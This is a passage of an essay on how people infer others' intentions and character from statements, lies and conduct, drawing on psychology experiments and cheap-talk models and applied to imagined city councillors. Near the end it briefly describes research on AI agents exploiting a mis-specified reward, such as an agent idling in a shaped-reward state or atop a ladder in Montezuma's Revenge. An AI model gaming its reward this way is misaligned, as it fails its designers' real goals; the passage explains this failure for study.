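In *Is it good to feel bad about littering?*, Schwartz and Inbar (2023) point out that people may judge rare cases, such as a man throwing someone off a lifeboat, differently from everyday behaviour. They instead used 16 ordinary misdeeds or questionable habits, including speeding, gossiping, telling small lies and eating meat. In the littering example, some participants read only that Kyle occasionally litters. Others also read that he thinks littering is wrong, or that he sees nothing wrong with it.

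The table shows how average ratings on seven-point scales changed compared with descriptions that didn't mention the person's beliefs. A positive number means people rated the act as more wrong or the character as better.

| Study | Participants | Wrongness of the act, if the person thinks it wrong | Character, if the person thinks it wrong | Character, if the person thinks it acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
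| 1 | 302 | +0.15 | +0.11 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 391 | +0.15 | +0.36 | −0.22 |
| 3 | 1,092 | +0.16 | +0.20 | −0.20 |

Participants thought slightly better of someone who believed his own behaviour was wrong, but slightly worse of what he did. In the third study, each participant read about only one person, so the result doesn't depend on participants comparing people with different beliefs.

Schwartz and Inbar think participants assumed that if Kyle considers littering wrong, he wishes he didn't litter. In the second study, this assumption statistically accounted for all of the improvement in his character ratings. Participants seem to have judged the act more harshly because they think people shouldn't break their own moral rules. They didn't come to think much worse of littering in general.

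We can apply this to Greta, the councillor who would tell Ana's lie but hold herself guilty. If both told the same lie for the same reason, people would probably think Greta's lie a little worse than Ana's but think Greta a slightly better person. This gives some support to Walzer's idea that a guilty politician looks better than one with no qualms. The differences in the table are small, but belief affected character ratings more when participants thought the behaviour less acceptable, so it might matter more for a serious lie by an official. But participants believed Kyle wished he would stop, whereas Greta has decided that she must lie and would do it again, so she might get less credit.

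Greta might also lose this advantage if she had campaigned for honesty. In another study that Schweinsberg and colleagues repeated, participants thought an animal rights activist who was caught hunting was untrustworthy and a bad person, even if they had no objection to hunting. This looks like the opposite of what Schwartz and Inbar found, since the activist also broke his own rule. Schwartz and Inbar discuss a similar finding about hypocrites, and suggest that it matters whether someone has condemned other people. Public condemnation leads others to expect that the speaker won't do what they condemn. Kyle misled nobody in this way, but Walzer's politician did, because he campaigned against torture before ordering it.

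### Good intentions and bad results

Ana and Boris both mean well, but one of their plans will turn out worse. Sarin and Cushman's *The Price of Good Intentions* starts from earlier evidence that people hold someone more responsible for causing harm while meaning well than for doing good while meaning harm.

Sarin and Cushman ran four studies to find out why. When participants didn't know what the two agents had done, they guessed that the well-meaning agent had acted worse. They considered both agents incompetent, since neither got what they wanted. But they thought the well-meaning agent had more control over the outcome and more effect on it. Sarin and Cushman suggest that people see well-meaning agents as better able to change what they do and get good results next time.

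Suppose Ana closes the city, the disease isn't airborne, and 200 people die. Residents who know she meant well, but not how she decided, may assume she acted foolishly. That may be unfair if the evidence supported 0.6, but it doesn't mean that her good intentions made her look worse. Sarin and Cushman compared well-meaning agents who did harm with ill-meaning agents who did good, so their result doesn't imply that people would prefer a councillor who wanted the 200 to die.

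Giner-Sorolla and Chapman come closer to isolating the effect of an agent's aim. They gave 139 students at an English university short stories in which they independently varied three things: whether the agent wanted to harm someone, whether the agent believed the act would cause harm, and whether it did. Wanting to cause harm had about twice as large an effect on ratings of bad character as believing that harm would follow, and about three and a half times as large an effect as the harm itself. This suggests that people judge character largely by what an agent wants, and so would rate Ana and Boris similarly. But beliefs and results also affected the ratings, so people might not rate the two exactly the same.

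Knowing that someone has a good character may also soften the blame for a particular act. In *Blame for Hum(e)an beings*, Murray, O'Neill and colleagues asked 151 adults how much to blame a man for something he did to his roommate, such as taking his ice cream. The story made clear whether he did it on purpose. Participants then learned of a virtue or vice in the man, such as honesty or dishonesty, and could revise their answer on a scale from −3 to 3. On average, they raised the blame by 1.76 points after learning of a vice and lowered it by 0.52 after learning of a virtue.

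In a second study, participants changed their answers after learning about a trait relevant to what the man had done, but made almost no change after learning about an irrelevant one, such as whether he was clean. This suggests that they weren't changing their answers only because the researchers invited them to. Murray and colleagues conclude that people blame someone more when a wrong act expresses a relevant vice, and less when it is out of character. A third study, with 351 adults, supported the further claim that this depends on whether people think the act reflects who the person is deep down.

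Ana's love of human life could therefore reduce the blame for her lie if people thought it relevant. But her readiness to deceive is relevant too, and in the first study vices changed people's judgments more than virtues did.

### Why these experiments don't settle the puzzle

In most of these experiments, the people being compared may want different things. A passenger on the lifeboat may want to save himself, while an animal researcher and a pet groomer have different jobs. The two hospital administrators could value lives equally and disagree about how to save them, but participants thought one cared less. Participants may have lowered their opinion of his character because of what he did, or because of what they thought it showed he cared about. We rule out the second reason for Ana and Boris by stipulating that they value the same thing.

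In a better test, researchers would tell participants that two councillors want only to save lives, and give each councillor's estimate of p. They could vary which plan involved a lie and which estimate proved correct. They would ask separately who acted worse, who had the better character and who should be in charge next time. If participants accepted that the councillors had the same aim and still thought worse of the liar's character, they would be counting honesty itself as part of good character. If they rated the two councillors' characters equally, that would suggest that people usually hold a lie against someone because they suspect a bad motive.

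Results might also differ between countries. Most participants were from the United States or other Western countries, and in the Pipeline Project six of the ten effects were larger in the United States than elsewhere. In one of the studies, participants compared a customer who left a full tip in pennies with one who left less money in notes. Americans consistently thought worse of the customer who left pennies, but Dutch participants thought worse of the one who left less money.

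Everyone could agree about who is better and still be wrong. Their judgments may also be a poor guide to whom a particular person should trust. Participants thought the man who beat the cat had the worse character, but a woman who had to live with one of the two men would have good reason to fear the cat beater less.

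## What a stated goal tells us about an agent

We know what Ana and Boris ultimately want only because the example stipulates it. The people of their city have heard Ana say that she only wants to save lives, but an official who wanted an excuse to rule by decree would say the same.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and the listener can't verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a better-informed sender who messages a receiver, whose action then affects them both. When the two want somewhat different things, the sender reveals only roughly what he knows.

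For example, an adviser knows how severe an outbreak is on a scale from 0 to 1, where every value is equally likely. The mayor wants the strictness of her response, on the same scale, to match the severity, but the adviser wants it to be 0.1 stricter. If she believed his exact figures, he would add 0.1 to each of them. She would learn to subtract it, he would add more, and soon she could learn nothing from the figures. He can still credibly tell her whether the outbreak is "mild" or "severe", provided that "mild" covers everything below 0.3. She responds to each word with the middle of its range, which is 0.15 for "mild" and 0.65 for "severe". At a severity of exactly 0.3, the adviser wants a response of 0.4, which is halfway between her two responses, so he doesn't care which word he uses. He prefers her response to "mild" below 0.3 and her response to "severe" above it, so he has no reason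 to lie. If he wanted the response to be only 0.01 stricter, they could use up to seven such grades. If he wanted it to be 0.25 stricter or more, she could learn nothing from what he said.

According to *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender whose interests exactly match the receiver's can reveal everything, while talk between people with exactly opposed interests is worth no more than babbling.

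Statements about one's own goals are harder to learn from than the adviser's report. The adviser wants a stricter response to a severe outbreak than to a mild one, so his preferences depend on the facts. But almost everyone who seeks power wants people's trust, whatever they plan to do with it. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, when a sender's preferences don't depend on the facts, every message he might actually send must be equally attractive to him. If "I only want to save lives" won more trust than "I want to be famous", nobody would admit to wanting fame, and listeners would learn nothing from the nobler claim.

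Real people aren't quite this unhelpful, because many dislike lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one extreme and models in which people can withhold information but can't lie at the other. Most conversation is probably somewhere in between. Little's *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* lists several reasons, apart from common interests, to believe someone who is trying to influence us. The message might be easier to send if it is true, we might be able to verify it, or the speaker might care about their reputation or have committed in advance to a way of reporting. Most of these reasons apply only weakly to Ana's statement about her motives, because nobody can inspect those motives. They apply better to her estimate of p, the probability that the disease is airborne, because other people could read the same reports.

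### Words and conduct as evidence

We can compare the value of a statement with the value of an act by using some invented figures. Say that 70% of officials mean well. Of the well-meaning ones, 95% profess a good aim, and so do 90% of the ill-meaning ones. Later, 10% of the well-meaning officials and 40% of the ill-meaning ones do something harmful, whether or not they professed a good aim. Among 10,000 officials, we would then expect these numbers:

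| | Well-meaning | Ill-meaning | Share who mean well |
|---|---|---|---|
| All officials | 7,000 | 3,000 | 70% |
| Those who profess a good aim | 6,650 | 2,700 | 71% |
| Those who profess it and then do harm | 665 | 1,080 | 38% |

Professing a good aim raises the probability that an official means well by only about one percentage point, because well-meaning and ill-meaning officials profess one almost equally often. Failing to profess one would be stronger evidence. Of the 650 officials who don't, 350 (54%) mean well. The harmful act is the strongest evidence, because ill-meaning officials are four times as likely to commit it.

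That ratio depends on the circumstances. If 30% of well-meaning officials would do the same under the same pressure, the act would lower the probability only from 71% to 65%. People who learn of Ana's lie should therefore ask how many well-meaning officials would have told it in her position, not how often well-meaning people lie in general.

A second harmful act would lower the 38% to 13%, but only if it was independent evidence. If Ana told two lies about the same outbreak because of one mistaken estimate, the second lie would add little evidence to the first.

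### Judging by harm instead of intent

Perhaps people shouldn't try so hard to work out what an agent wants. In *Enemies vs Malefactors*, the AI researcher Nate Soares (2023) argues that communities should defend themselves against people who repeatedly do harm, whether or not those people intend it. One of his examples is Sam Bankman-Fried. After FTX collapsed, many people who had trusted Bankman-Fried debated whether he had cynically exploited effective altruism or had sincerely but recklessly tried to do good.

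Soares doubts that these possibilities divide cleanly. He thinks most people who exploit a community tell themselves stories that justify their behaviour, and that anyone who could read their minds would find what looked like good-faith efforts to live by the community's values. If he is right, many of the ill-meaning officials who profess a good aim aren't lying, so getting better at detecting lies wouldn't help much. He suggests calling someone with a pattern of ill effects a "malefactor", regardless of intent, and would treat most arguments about whether such a person is malicious as recreation.

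The figures above give his argument some support. Of the well-meaning officials, 10% do harm. Suppose that one in five of them is reckless and does harm 42% of the time, while the others are careful and do harm 2% of the time. A well-meaning official who has done harm once is then 84% likely to be reckless, and has about a 36% chance of doing harm on the next similar occasion, compared with 40% for an ill-meaning official. So even if we were certain that this person meant well, we would have almost as much reason to take precautions as we would with an ill-meaning official.

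Several readers thought Soares had gone too far. Jeff Kaufman gave two reasons to care about intent. If someone with good intentions went wrong, others can learn to avoid the same mistake. And a well-meaning person showing warning signs may only need advice, whereas someone with bad intentions should probably be expelled. Soares agreed. Richard Korzekwa described a bicycle racer on his team who accepted a drink from a rival, then threw the half-full bottle into a ditch. The team nearly expelled him, but the person in charge talked to him first and found that he hadn't understood how badly he was violating the sport's norms. He seemed genuinely sorry, and he behaved much better afterwards.

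Others worried that the new label would encourage witch hunts. Soares had admitted that he didn't know how to strengthen a community's defences without hurting some innocent people. But ignoring professed intentions also has an advantage. A reader called ao pointed out that being lenient with people who seem to mean well gives everyone a reason to convince themselves that they mean well.

A reader replying to *Enemies vs Malefactors* mentioned abortion, which raises a harder problem for this puzzle. Each side thinks the other is doing something monstrous, so a rule of punishing harm regardless of intent might lead both sides to fight. Ana and Boris are in a similar position even though they have the same values. Each thinks the other's plan will lead to more than 200 deaths, so each could call the other a malefactor before anyone has died. They couldn't agree to count the lie itself as a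 harm either, since both object to lying only for its effects. But they could both recognise a record of past estimates that proved badly wrong.

### Why shared ends still matter

Someone who shares our ends but is wrong about the means can be persuaded. At Ana's p of 0.6, the odds that the disease is airborne are 3 to 2. Suppose Boris brings her a test result that is four times as likely if the disease isn't airborne. The odds fall to 3 to 8, so p is now about 0.27. This is below 5/12, so she gives up the closure, and Boris doesn't have to threaten her or offer her anything. An official who wanted the closure for the power it gave her would care about the result only because she might need to hide it.

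A shared end also matters in future situations, to which an agent's record may be a poor guide. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) uses a game to explain why people care about one another's motives as well as their actions. Two partners interact repeatedly, with, say, a 90% chance of another round after each one. The first partner earns 1 in each round by cooperating, so a lasting relationship is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 to her. Cheating would earn her 2 in 80% of rounds and 20 in the rest. Before she decides, she can look at how large the temptation is.

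If her partner lets her look, she will cheat whenever she sees a 20, because that is more than the relationship is worth. He gains 1 when she cooperates and loses 5 when she cheats, so dealing with her would cost him

0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2

per round on average, and he would do better to leave. But suppose he leaves as soon as he sees her look. Looking and then cheating would earn her 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6 on average, which is less than 10, so she does better never to look. He can then rely on her even in the rounds when cheating would pay best.

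Hoffman and colleagues think this is why we are impressed by a colleague who agrees to proofread a paper without asking how long it is, and distrust politicians who consult their pollsters before taking a position. An official who protects the public only because it wins votes may stop when it no longer does, but one who values people's lives for their own sake has no such reason to stop.

However, this argument addresses only the risk that officials will be tempted by personal gain. Ana can't be bribed, but she and Boris both check before each announcement whether a lie would save lives. If people mainly need to know whether an official announcement is true, they would do better to trust Dmitri, who rules out lying before he considers the consequences. They might reasonably trust Ana with the city's money but not believe what she tells them about the disease.

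A long record of good conduct can also mislead. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. In his models, an agent can show reliability only through actions, so it benefits from building a reputation by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. But sometimes it then benefits from exploiting that reputation. An adviser who has told the truth for ten years might be honest, or might have been waiting for a decision worth lying about.

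One precaution is to begin with decisions that matter less. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) analyses repeated cheap talk in which only one party knows how far their interests conflict. In a class of equilibria that are good for the players, the stakes rise over time if the potential conflict is large. This limits what the trusting party can lose early on. An impatient opportunist may reveal himself while the stakes are still low, though a patient one could still pass every small test.

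### Agents who will not change their minds

We can persuade a person who shares our ends only if they respond to evidence. Suppose Ana were 99.9% sure that the disease was airborne. Boris's test result would lower this only to about 99.6%, and to change her vote she would need evidence about 1,400 times as likely if the disease wasn't airborne as if it was. If she also believed that he had invented the result, she wouldn't change her estimate at all. She would still want exactly what he wants, but he could stop her only with the methods he would use against an enemy.

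A selfish official might be safer in this respect. If she wanted only to keep her job, she would drop the closure if voters turned against it, whatever she believed about the disease. But she would be dangerous wherever voters couldn't see what she was doing. The Ana who is almost certain would be dangerous when she was wrong, so whether people should prefer the selfish official depends on how well they can monitor her and how often Ana is mistaken.

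One way to find out whether someone is open to correction is to tell them about the harm they are doing and watch how they respond. A reader of *Enemies vs Malefactors* recommended this, reasoning that a person who causes harm by accident will stop once they understand. Another reader thought that mistakes that don't recur after correction are probably honest, whereas "mistakes" that continue and keep pushing events in the same direction probably serve some purpose, even if the person isn't conscious of it.

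We can add this test to the invented figures by supposing that 80% of the well-meaning officials who did harm stop after a warning, as do 30% of the ill-meaning ones. The probability that an official means well then rises from 38% to 62% if he stops and falls to 15% if he carries on. His response to the warning is therefore much better evidence of his aims than his original statement of them, though an ill-meaning official who knows that others are watching may stop only while they watch.

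The test can also be unfair to people who mean well. One reader warned that it is "a trap" to assume that a well-intentioned person is always likely to improve with feedback, since some destructive habits are too deep for advice to change. Another reader described a colleague who kept hurting people while trying to help them become more rational. The colleague corrected each mistake and then hurt someone in a new way. The colleague was open to correction in one sense, but the sensible response was still to tell them to stop giving that kind of help. Similarly, Ana might accept every correction to her estimates and still be too ready to close cities. People would then need to check whether her later estimates were more accurate than her earlier ones.

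Ana could make the test fairer by saying in advance what would change her mind. Almost anything she might do is compatible with "I want to save lives." She could just as easily say "I will withdraw the closure if p falls below 5/12," and people could then check whether she meant it once the evidence came in.

### When a means looks like an end

Conduct is usually better evidence than words, but it can be ambiguous because people pursue some things only as means. Marklund and colleagues warn against mixing means with ends in the goals of AI systems. In their example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. An AI assistant that wrongly assumed she enjoyed them would cook more vegetables, when it should look for healthier ice cream.

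Their main example shows how much damage this kind of mistake can do. An agent moves between three states. The starting state gives no reward, the intermediate state gives −1 per step, and the goal gives a large reward, say 100. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the start, where each attempt to leave has only a small chance of success, say 1%. If it keeps going back to the goal, it averages about 0.97 per step. Now suppose its designers set the reward for the intermediate state to 5, because that state leads to the goal. The agent can then get 5 per step by staying there, compared with an average of about 1.03 by going on, so it stays and never reaches the goal. By the designers' real standard, it gets −1 at every step, which is the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues describe a similar failure in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to climb a ladder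 to get a key, but an agent trained on a reward function learned from human feedback stayed at the top of the ladder.

Two people can also behave identically for different reasons until their circumstances change. *Stable distribution of reciprocity motives in a population* describes an experiment based on a trust game, in which an investor gives some or all of $10 to a trustee. The experimenters multiply the amount by 4, and the trustee decides how much to give back. Trustees commonly return about half. They may want equal shares, or they may want to avoid disappointing the investor, who expects half. To tell these motives apart, the experimenters sometimes multiplied the money by 2 or 6 instead and told only the trustee. If the investor gave the full $10, trustees with different motives would return these amounts:

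| Trustee's motive | Multiplied by 4 | Multiplied by 2 | Multiplied by 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share equally | $20 | $10 | $30 |
| Meet the investor's expectations | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Follow whichever principle costs less | $20 | $10 | $20 |

About 40% of trustees mainly shared equally, 10% mainly met expectations, and 40% switched between the two principles to benefit themselves. Nobody could have told these three groups apart in the ordinary game.

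Ana's decision to close the city is ambiguous in the same way. When closure would save the most lives in an outbreak, an official who loves life and an official who loves giving orders would both choose it. People could learn more from her choice in an earlier emergency, if there was one in which she knew that closing the city would give her more power but save fewer lives.
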